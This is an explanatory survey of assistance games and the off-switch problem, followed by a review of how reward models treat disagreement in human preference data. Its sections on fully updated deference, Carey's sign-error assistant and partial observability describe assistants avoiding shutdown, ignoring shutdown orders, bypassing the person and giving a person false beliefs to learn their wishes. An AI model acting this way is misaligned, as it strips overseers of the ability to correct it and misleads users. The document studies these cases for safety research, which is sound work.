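To decide what to do, the assistant needs some account of how the person behaves. If a designer fixes a rule π(a_H | s, θ), which gives the probability that a person who wants θ takes action a_H in state s, the person becomes part of the assistant's environment. The game is then a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a planning problem in which part of the state, here θ, is hidden. Whenever the person acts, the assistant multiplies its probability for each θ by π(a_H | s, θ) and rescales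 the results to add up to 1. Suppose it thinks a colleague is equally likely to want quiet or light, and the colleague picks a room that people who want quiet choose 90% of the time and people who want light choose 10% of the time. Its probability that the colleague wants quiet then rises from 50% to 90%. The rule plays the same role as Armstrong and Mindermann's planner, and if it is wrong, the assistant can draw the wrong conclusions about what the person wants.

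Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that the best pair of policies for the two parties can be found by solving a single POMDP, in which each hidden state is a combination of s and θ. In at least one best pair, the assistant chooses its actions using only the current state and its belief about θ.

They prefer to treat the person as a second player, because people can teach. In one of their examples, a person values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ each. The person first makes two items, and then the assistant makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Working alone, someone with θ = 0.52 would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But an assistant that starts with every θ equally likely would learn only that θ is above ½. It would make 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to this person. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but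 the assistant infers that θ is about ½ and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

### Adding hidden facts

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which neither party necessarily sees the state of the world. Each receives observations whose probabilities depend on the state and both parties' actions. The assistant now needs a joint belief about s and θ, like the one in the meeting-room example.

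The person also has to work out the state from observations, so the model includes the person's beliefs. Most of the results assume that these are the beliefs of an ideal reasoner. Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows the rules of the game and the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs about the world, whose probabilities match how often things turn out true. This assumption fits the colleague who is wrong about the quiet room because someone moved the furniture, since good reasoning from old observations can mislead, but it doesn't fit a colleague who is simply overconfident.

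The extra generality makes the game much harder to solve. It also lets the modeller choose where to put some facts. Because the reward depends on both s and θ, a fact such as whether a room is quiet could go into θ instead of s. This choice matters once the assistant can consult the person.

### The off-switch game

An assistant can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so most fixed goals give it a reason to prevent that. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when an assistant would leave its off switch alone. The assistant is considering one action, which is worth U to the person. It can take the action immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or defer by proposing the action and waiting for the person to either allow it or switch the assistant off.

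Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, the same odds as in the meeting-room example. The expected value of acting at once is again 2.

If the doubt is about the person's wishes, the person knows U, so they allow the action when it is worth +10 and switch the assistant off when it is worth −10. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Now suppose the assistant knows what the person wants, but neither of them knows some relevant fact, such as whether fog will delay a flight. The person faces the same odds as the assistant, finds that the action is worth 2 on average, and lets it go ahead. Deferring is therefore worth 2, the same as acting.

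When only the person knows a relevant fact, the assistant has the same reason to defer as when only the person knows what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this in a footnote. Even an assistant that knew the person's wishes exactly could need an off switch, because the person might know something that makes its plan disastrous. But if the fact is in a record that the person has not read, the assistant should read the record.

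| What the assistant doubts | Act at once | Defer | Look it up, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wish the person knows | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| A fact only the person knows | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| A fact in a record nobody has opened | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| A fact nobody can find out yet | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Only uncertainty that the person can resolve gives the assistant a reason to defer. Suppose acting at once is worth 2, and deferring, after subtracting 1 for the interruption, is worth 5 if the person can resolve the uncertainty and 1 if they can't. An assistant that mistakes uncertainty about the weather for uncertainty about what the person wants will defer, expecting 5, and get 1. An assistant that makes the opposite mistake will expect only 1 from deferring, so it will act at once and get 2 when it could have had 5.

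The first mistake also distorts what the assistant learns. When the person approves the gamble on the fog, an assistant that takes the doubt to be about the person's wishes becomes certain that U is +10, although the true probability is still 0.6. If a reliable forecast then becomes available for 1 point, checking it would raise the expected value from 2 to 5, but this assistant sees no reason to check because it is already certain.

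Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that, if the person knows U and always decides correctly, the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is the smaller of E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0). Here these are 6 and 4, so the advantage is 4. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad.

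Planning research usually ignores uncertainty about rewards because an agent that cannot learn more about its reward function will behave the same way if it replaces all the candidate reward functions with their average. An off switch makes this uncertainty matter because a person's decision to use it is evidence about the reward.

### When the person can make mistakes

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that whether an assistant should defer depends on how confident it is in its own choice and in the person's. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how little human error it can take to make deferring the worse option. An assistant is considering an expensive hotel, and thinks its value to the traveller is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40. If the assistant asks first, there is a 90% chance that the traveller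 will say yes, and the hotel is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth only slightly more, at 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If the traveller's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking.

In the earlier example, deferring remains worthwhile at a much higher error rate. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε, deferring is worth 6 − 10ε, which stays above 2 until the error rate reaches 40%. The threshold is lower for the hotel assistant because it was already fairly sure it was right.

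Neth also questions whether an AI agent would always value learning. The usual proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may reasonably turn down free information, because the information could be misleading.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for the effect of human error when the assistant's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

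advantage of deferring = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

A correction is a decision by the person that overrides the assistant's best guess. The slope is how quickly the person's probability of approving rises with U. The variance σ² includes every kind of uncertainty, but the slope depends on what the person knows. If the person does not know whether there will be fog, their approval does not vary with it, so the slope is zero and no amount of uncertainty gives the assistant a reason to defer.

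Designers could try to make an assistant more willing to defer by overstating its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that it made the assistant less useful, especially when the assistant had more actions to choose from. The results were best when the assistant's uncertainty matched the evidence.

### What if each party knows something the other doesn't?

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the available code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

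| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. They refuse on version 1.0, where the average value is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is 2, so the expected result is 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern, which raises the expected result to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best possible arrangement.

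The assistant in this example is certain about what the person wants. Both want the files gone and the computer working, so all the uncertainty is about the world. The assistant still has a reason to defer to the person in one case and bypass them in the other, because the assistant and the person each know something the other doesn't.

Garber and colleagues also prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to the person's, and that it never needs to defer if the person's observations add nothing to its own. Giving the person more information can nevertheless make the assistant defer less.

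They show this with a second version of the example, with three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the two do best when the assistant always defers and the person approves only on version 2.0. The expected result is then 1. If the person can see the full number, they do best when the assistant runs code A without asking and defers only on code B. The person then knows that any proposal involves code B, and refuses it only on version 1.0. This raises the expected result to 8/6, or about 1.33, compared with 7/6 if the assistant kept deferring on both types of code.

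In this arrangement, the person can infer which code the assistant has from its decision to defer, and the better-informed person can make use of that. But signalling is only part of the explanation, because Garber and colleagues find that extra information can reduce deference even when the person ignores what the assistant's behaviour implies.

Full communication removes the problem, since either party can tell the other everything and let them decide, but limited communication may not. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the assistant one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

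In all these examples, the assistant bypasses the person because this gives the person a better expected result. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may leave out things people care about, which could include keeping control. They also do not settle whether games like these are common in practice.

### Reasons to limit what the person sees

An assistant can also affect what the person knows. Emmons and colleagues begin with a case in which an ideal assistant reveals more. The assistant tries to install software on a remote machine, and the installation succeeds half the time. Before installing, it can turn on a log that shows the person the result. The person then chooses whether to run an experiment, worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without the log, the person should not run the experiment, and gets 0. With the log, they run it only when the installation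 has worked, for an expected value of 0.5, so the best assistant turns on the log.

They then find three reasons why an assistant that shares the person's goals might show the person less than it could.

One reason for an assistant to hide information is to pass on facts that only it knows. Suppose a person asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant can tell which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. If it cannot send a message, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. The person sees fewer versions but is sure to pick one that works. This reason disappears if the assistant can tell the person what it knows, sending messages carries no penalty, and the person understands them.

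Another reason for an assistant to mislead a person is to learn what they want. For example, a person may care strongly whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, but only weakly about which of two brands of processor it has. Both machines on offer have ordinary processors, so the person's choice would reveal only the weak preference. The assistant will later have to choose between the two types of computer for them. By making one machine look as if it had graphics chips, it can learn the strong preference now. It reduces its own intent uncertainty by giving the person a false belief about the world. The assistant no longer has this reason to mislead if the person can state their preferences or deliberately uses their choice to signal them.

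The assistant may also hide information to make a decision easier. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that the person makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value, following a standard formula. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average, and the person picks it about 98% of the time, for an expected value of 3.93. With the manual, they pick it only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, and the expected value falls to 3.86.

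The last result depends heavily on the formula. In the calculation, the person does worse with the manual because they choose carelessly when little is at stake. The manual's length has no effect. A person who read "this setting is slightly better" and always chose that setting would lose nothing by seeing the manual.

Emmons and colleagues call all this "interference" rather than "deception", because a person who knows the assistant's policy becomes less certain but can still have calibrated beliefs. Someone using a real assistant is unlikely to know its policy that well, so the person choosing between computers would probably just believe that one of them had graphics chips.

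### Does deference end once the assistant has learned enough?

In the off-switch result, the assistant has a reason to defer only while the person knows something the assistant does not. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute about this between two research organisations. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, at Berkeley, favours assistance games as an approach to AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the approach will fail because of what it calls the problem of *fully updated deference*.

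The argument starts from the fact that an assistant can learn what a person wants by watching them, reading what they have written and asking them questions, without letting them switch it off. Once it has learned all it can, it gains no new information from the person's decision about whether to switch it off, and the person may still decide wrongly. The assistant can average over any uncertainty that no evidence could remove and act as if its goal were fixed. An assistant that foresees this has a reason to avoid being switched off even while it is still learning, so that it can finish and then act.

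Suppose the person in the ±10 example presses the wrong button 5% of the time. Deferring is then worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. If the assistant could disable the switch, learn the person's wishes perfectly by watching them, and then decide, it would expect 6. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al.) acknowledges that its model leaves out this possibility, because the person's use of the switch is the assistant's only source of information.

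One reply is that nothing has gone wrong here, because an assistant that has learned what the person wants will do it, and overriding a slip of the finger helps them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. The objection is much stronger if the assistant has learned the wrong thing and is sure of it. Defenders of assistance games can answer that an assistant with a good prior and a good model of the person will end up with the right beliefs, but more data cannot correct a false assumption in that model, such as the assumption that Carla knows the college has abolished the certificate.

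*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of an assistant whose model contains an error. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) The assistant can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The risky route is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the assistant calculates the value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both numbers are higher than 1, so the faulty assistant takes the risky route whatever the person advises. Both are also higher than 0, the value of shutting down, so it ignores an instruction to shut down.

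In 5% of cases, the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, and these cases subtract 2.5 from the expected result. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected result is negative whatever the person does. The faulty assistant is properly uncertain about θ throughout, but this doesn't help because the error is in a part of the model that the assistant treats as certain. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply because it requires the assistant to have correct beliefs about what the person wants.

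If the programmers instead force the assistant to obey a shutdown instruction, the person can ask for the safe route and shut the assistant down if it takes the other one, which gives an expected result of 0.9. But a faulty assistant will bypass the point where the person could stop it if it can find a way. Rewarding the assistant for shutting down does not solve this, because a large enough reward makes a working assistant shut down too. Carey also tries a reward that exactly compensates the assistant for what it would lose, but the outcome then depends on whether avoiding the switch brings a tiny gain or loss.

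Errors about the world can have the same effect. Carey considers a safeguard in which the assistant follows the person's instructions for a while, checks how well its model predicts them, and defers permanently if the predictions are poor. Suppose the assistant records two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. The person always chooses the good one, so the assistant's predictions look perfect. It then starts acting on its own and always performs the bad one. The safeguard fails because it tests whether the assistant understands the person's wishes, and the assistant's mistake is about what its actions are.

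Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small, separate piece of code that programmers can verify, and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The assistant must also have no incentive to remove it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. It combines uncertainty with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked.

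### Reading actions as signals

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) address a related problem, in which the assistant is too confident before it has learned enough. Suppose a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, wide or tall, and two blocks are already in place. The person will add a block, and then the robot will add the last one. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

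Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2 and assumes that the person acts as if working alone. Someone who wants the wide shape would then always put their block at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape would do so half the time. When the robot sees a block at the side, its probability for the wide shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top. If the person had put their block on top, the robot's probability for the tall shape would have risen to 1. A person who wants the wide shape therefore has no way to get it. The same happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below one third, however rational it assumes the person is.

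Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume instead that the person chooses an action partly for the information it gives the robot. Someone who wants the tall shape does slightly better by starting on top, because a robot that sometimes makes mistakes is then less likely to be confused. The robot therefore takes a block placed at the side as a sign that the person wants the wide shape. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain of this, however unlikely it thought the wide shape was at first, so the person can always correct it with a single move.

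The proof covers games in which each goal has its own signal and sending the signal loses nothing. If the person is only approximately rational, the method may require them to choose very precisely, because the advantage of starting on top can be tiny. The true goal must also be among those the robot is considering, so the method would not fix Carey's sign error. It makes a robot with a mistaken prior easy to correct but doesn't help one with a mistaken model, so it answers only part of the objection about fully updated deference.

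The robot can also infer too much from an action. Suppose people want the wide shape 20% of the time, as the robot expects, but they all act as if working alone. A robot that doesn't treat their actions as signals will always build the tall shape and be right 80% of the time. One that treats every action as a signal will build the wide shape whenever it sees a block at the side, and be right only 60% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mention earlier work that raised this concern, and reply that their robot still gives the person more control over the result. That control depends on the person seeing the blocks correctly, which the model assumes. Someone who misjudged the blocks' positions could send the wrong signal, and the robot would treat it as certain evidence of what they wanted.

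## What does the noise in human preference data stand for?

People who compare a language model's answers often disagree about which is better. Standard training assumes that they share one reward function and treats their disagreement as random. *Preference noise* is the part of their comparisons that a reward model treats as random. It can come from indifference, from differences in what people want, or from differences in what they believe. Newer reward models can partly distinguish indifference from firm disagreement, but comparisons alone cannot show whether people who firmly disagree want different things or believe different things about the facts.

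### How votes become rewards

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of getting a rater's vote. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward option a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that votes can reveal only these gaps, not the rewards themselves.

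The formula is the two-option case of *Boltzmann-rational* choice, in which a person picks each option with probability proportional to e^(βr). Here r is the option's reward, and β measures how closely choices follow rewards. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at very high β they almost always pick the best option. The Bradley-Terry formula sets β to 1 for everyone. The same formula results from assuming that a person adds a random error to each answer's reward, with the same spread for every person and answer, and picks the answer with the higher total.

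Training fits the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A. If the model predicts that a rater prefers A with probability p, the average log-probability of their choices is 0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.6. The reward gap is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Another 10,000 votes with the same split would make this estimate more precise but not change it.

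Developers usually build the reward model from a language model, replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. They may have only one vote on each pair of answers, so the reward model has to infer the likely split from similar pairs. When developers have several votes, many keep only the majority's choice, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. A 60% majority then looks unanimous, which makes the reward gap even larger.

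Training the language model on these rewards can exaggerate a small majority. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight τ, for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. Liu, Shi and Sun show that the best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward. If the model was equally likely to give A or B, a reward 0.41 higher for A makes it give A 60% of the time when τ is 1, but 98% of the time when τ is 0.1. *Direct preference optimization*, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons without a reward model, relies on the same formula.

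### Three causes of a 60% majority

Suppose a visitor asks how to get from the station to the museum. One answer recommends the bus and another the tram, and 60 of 100 raters prefer the answer with the bus. This could happen in at least three ways:

- The bus and the tram are about equally fast and equally cheap, and the raters hardly care which they take.
- The bus is cheaper and the tram is faster. Sixty raters firmly want to save money, and 40 firmly want to save time.
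- All 100 raters want the fastest route. Roadworks are delaying trams and taxis but not the bus, which takes another road, and 40 raters don't know about them.

| Why 60% chose the bus | Best response to a new visitor | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Near-indifference | Recommend either | 0.41 |
| Different wishes | Ask whether price or speed matters more | 0.41 |
| A fact that 40% have wrong | Check the traffic | 0.41 |

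An assistant that always recommends the bus does no harm if people are nearly indifferent. If their wishes differ, it gives the wrong advice to 40 visitors in 100. If they disagree only about the traffic, the bus suits either everyone or nobody, depending on whether the majority is right about it. Asking the visitor would not help in that case, because the visitor also wants the fastest route and may not know about the roadworks either. Real majorities will often have all three causes.

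Liu, Shi and Sun illustrate preference learning with a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of chatbot answers. When asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking the latest sources. The rater preferred the second answer. A rater who wanted the same information but thought Zuma was still in office could have chosen the first. The formula would count that choice as evidence that the correct answer had a lower reward.

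### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) generalises this problem. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, their goal, an error of judgement, or facts available to the rater but not to the model. A rater's false belief about the traffic would also count.

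They prove that, when hidden context is present, standard training ranks answers by the *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of votes it wins against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and the same number of comparisons for every pair of answers. Training adjusts the rewards until each answer's predicted total wins match its actual total, except for the effect of a small penalty on large rewards. An answer that wins more votes overall therefore gets a higher reward, whichever answers it beats.

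This can reverse a majority. Suppose the raters with different wishes also consider an answer that recommends a taxi. Those who want to save money prefer the bus, then the tram, then the taxi. Those who want to save time prefer the tram, then the taxi, then the bus. The answers win these shares of the votes:

| | Against the bus | Against the tram | Against the taxi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
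| Bus | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tram | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Taxi | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The tram now gets the highest reward, about 0.3 above the bus, although 60% of raters still prefer the bus to the tram. The table would be the same if everyone wanted the fastest route but 40 raters had not heard about the roadworks. Those who had heard would rank the routes bus, tram, taxi, and the others would rank them tram, taxi, bus. The tram would then get the highest reward even though it is slower than the bus for everyone.

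Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a well-known weakness of the Borda count. If the 60 who favour the bus claimed to prefer the taxi to the tram, the tram's average would fall to 40% and the bus would win.

Standard training also ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users who need it and −1 to the rest, its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of raters prefer answers without it, so training gives including it a lower reward than leaving it out.

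In the same way, training on preference data can teach an assistant not to ask questions. The raters above who disagree about price and speed might each value the recommendation that is right for them at 10, the wrong one at −10, and a clarifying question at 9. Each rater knows what they want, so each prefers the right recommendation to the question and the question to the wrong recommendation. On average, raters choose the bus answer in 60% of its comparisons, the question in 50% and the tram answer in 40%. Training therefore favours recommending the bus, which is worth 2 on average, over asking, which is worth 9.

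Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Standard training recovers it if hidden context adds independent random errors with the same distribution to every answer. This assumption is reasonable for raters who are nearly indifferent, but not for those who firmly disagree.

### Estimating a spread for each answer

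*Distributional preference learning*, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, estimates a range of possible values for each answer instead of a single reward. One version gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts the votes with

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Another version divides the scale into evenly spaced values and estimates a probability for each. In both versions, the spread is meant to represent hidden context. It does not represent a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as more votes come in.

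In the museum example, the bus wins only 60% of votes against both the tram and the taxi, even though every rater prefers the tram to the taxi. A model of this kind can fit that pattern by giving the bus a wide spread. The spread shows that people disagree about the bus, but it would be the same whether they disagreed about price and speed or about the roadworks.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the method on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1, where each option's average value equalled its number. The value was certain for options below 0.8, but from 0.8 upwards a hidden coin toss set it to either twice the number or zero. Ordinary training gave scores that closely followed the Borda count, which ranks the options at 0.9 and 0.4 equally. The new method correctly found a wide spread of values for the options above 0.8.

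They then used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The method had no information about which standard applied to each pair, but it detected that something was missing. With the mean-and-spread version, the visible text explained 0.89 of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

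They also tested the reward models on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so for 25.1% of prompts. The version with evenly spaced values did so for 32.1% when it ranked answers by their average value, and for 13.4% when it ranked them by a pessimistic value near the bottom of each answer's range. With the pessimistic ranking, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. They did not train a chatbot on these rewards.

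Pessimism works well here because a safe answer should usually rank above a helpful but harmful one. In the museum example, it would favour the tram over the bus, because opinions about the bus vary more. If raters differ over price and speed, the tram is a sensible compromise because it is everyone's first or second choice. But if they differ only because some haven't heard about the roadworks, pessimism rejects the fastest route.

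### Uncertainty from too little data

Many newer reward models measure a different kind of uncertainty, which comes from having too few training examples. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate it. Two train several versions of part of the network and measure how much their rewards differ. One switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much its rewards change. The fourth calculates a range of plausible settings for the final layer. Each method produces a reward and a margin of error.

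*RewardUQ* assumes that every answer has one fixed reward and that all the irreducible noise comes from the random choice in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the model estimates a reward gap of 0.41 between the bus and the tram, with a margin of 0.5 on each reward, the predicted share of votes for the bus lies between about 36% and 80%. With enough data, that range narrows toward 60% and the model becomes certain of the gap, whichever of the three causes produced it.

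Better calibration would not reveal the cause either, because a model that predicts 60% when 60% of people prefer the bus is perfectly calibrated in all three cases. The methods that *RewardUQ* tested were reasonably well calibrated, with average errors below 0.1 in the predicted probabilities. No method was consistently best, and the choice of starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method.

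*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses this kind of uncertainty to decide which prompts need new labels. For each prompt, the language model writes 20 answers, and 20 versions of the reward model each pick the best one. If their picks are widely spread, the system gets a label from a trusted source. Otherwise it uses the reward model's judgement. On one small language model, this required about 27,300 trusted labels, compared with 45,300 for the closest rival method. The two methods did about equally well on a test of instruction-following.

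The system also discards pairs on which each version of the reward model predicts a nearly even vote, roughly between 29% and 71%. Singhal and colleagues regard these pairs as inherently ambiguous. Discarding them loses little if people are nearly indifferent. But the filter would also discard the pair that shows a need to ask about price and speed, and the pair that a traffic report would settle. Votes on such pairs are also highly informative about the reward model's settings. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that this information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of either outcome. When p is 60%, p(1 − p) is 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25.

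The experiments could not show what the filter does to real disagreement, because the trusted labels came from another reward model, which always ranks a given pair the same way. Turning the filter off made only a small difference. Singhal and colleagues leave tests with human feedback to future work.

### Fixing the scale of disagreement

The mean-and-spread model has another problem, which Fang and colleagues set out to solve. The formula predicts the same votes if we add a constant to every mean, or if we multiply every mean and every standard deviation by 10. The size of a spread therefore has no fixed meaning, even with unlimited comparisons.

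Their solution is to add two yes-or-no labels to individual answers, which they call *anchors*. One records whether the answer is above a low threshold of quality, τ₁, and the other whether it is above a high threshold, τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the share of judgements above each threshold. The standard deviation and mean are then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

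Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgements put an answer above the lower threshold and 16% put it above the upper one, its mean is 0 and standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 4. Labels like these from people could let a model distinguish an answer everyone finds acceptable from one that some love and others hate.

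In the experiments, however, the anchor labels came from an existing reward model and from language models acting as judges. With one of the four training datasets, an ordinary reward model chose the better answer in 79.4% of pairs on RewardBench, a standard test, and a mean-and-spread model without anchors did so in 78.7%. With anchors, the mean-and-spread model chose correctly in 79.9% to 83.8% of pairs, depending on the judge. Some of this gain may come from the judges' knowledge of which answers are good, which the models without anchors did not receive. Each judge also gave each answer only one overall score, so the anchors contained no information about how much people disagreed about it.

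In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use ratings on a scale instead of comparisons. Their model predicts a range of likely ratings for each answer. They then adjust the ranges on examples held back from training until about 90% of the true ratings fall inside, a technique called *conformal prediction*. The model's predictions are more accurate for the half of the test answers with the narrowest ranges. On one dataset, it explained 54% of the variation in ratings for that half, compared with 36% for an ordinary model on a random half. The best rival method reached 53%.

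Ratings can distinguish indifference from firm disagreement. Raters who hardly care will give the bus and the tram similar scores, while those who firmly disagree will give the bus both high and low ones. But Pan and colleagues treat the width of the range as error in measuring a single true reward. When training the language model, they multiply the effect of each answer by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance),

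where the noise variance comes from the width. If the signal variance is 4, an answer with a noise variance of 1 keeps 80% of its effect, and one with a noise variance of 16 keeps only 20%. The method would therefore reduce the effect of the bus answer in the same way whether raters had different budgets or different information about the traffic. Pan and colleagues mainly tested the reward model and leave broader tests of the resulting language models to future work.

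### Adding the measures together

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures both a shortage of data and disagreement between raters, and then combines them. The score for an action is

J = μ / (1 + λ(α σ_m + β σ_h)).

Here μ is the action's average estimated value, σ_m is the disagreement between several learned estimates of that value, and σ_h is the disagreement between raters. λ, α and β set the strength of each penalty. With all three set to 1, an action with a μ of 10 scores 3.3 whether σ_m is 2 and σ_h is 0 or σ_m is 0 and σ_h is 2. More experience would help in the first case and asking the raters a question might help in the second, but the score doesn't show which case applies.

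Singha tested the method in small grid worlds with "trap" squares that gave a reward but distracted the agent from its real goal. In the largest grid, visits to traps over 100 episodes fell from about 4,290 to 274. Reaching the goal was worth 10, but the agent's average reward was only 1.23, which suggests that it seldom got there. The three raters were simulated, and their disagreement mixed random errors with different interpretations of the goal. None of them had a false belief about the grid, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would handle one.

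### Do any of these methods separate wishes from beliefs?

None of these methods does. They differ in what they measure, and some can identify indifference:

| Method | What its uncertainty measures | Can it tell indifference from firm disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Effects of anything hidden from the model | Partly, from votes on other answers |
| *RewardUQ* | Too little data | No |
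| Singhal and colleagues | Too little data, with a separate filter for near-even votes | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Spread of an answer's quality on a fixed scale | Yes, if people provide the anchor labels |
| Pan and colleagues | Range of likely ratings | Yes, if the ratings reflect different people's views |
| Singha | Too little data plus disagreement between raters | No, once it adds the two |

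Firm disagreement remains ambiguous because rescaling people's wishes can have the same effect on their choices as changing their beliefs, which is also why Ana and Ben looked alike. Suppose the well-informed raters put the chance of delays on the road at 90%, and the others put it at 10%. The second group would cast the same votes as they do now if they also put it at 90%, but valued every outcome with delays a ninth as much and every outcome on a clear road nine times as much. If ratings depend only on expected value, their ratings and anchor labels would stay the same too.

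Such wishes would be strange, because these raters would care 81 times as much as they really do about a journey on a clear road, relative to one with delays. Savage's assumption of state-independent utility would rule out such wishes, but these methods can't apply such an assumption because none of them represents what raters believe.

Two other approaches that Liu, Shi and Sun describe keep track of individual raters, but each fixes in advance whether a disagreement counts as error or taste. One gives each rater their own β, a measure of reliability or expertise, but assumes that everyone has the same reward function, so the raters who chose the tram would appear unreliable even if they wanted to save time. The other learns a separate reward function for each rater or group. With that approach, the same raters would appear to like trams, even if they just hadn't heard about the roadworks.

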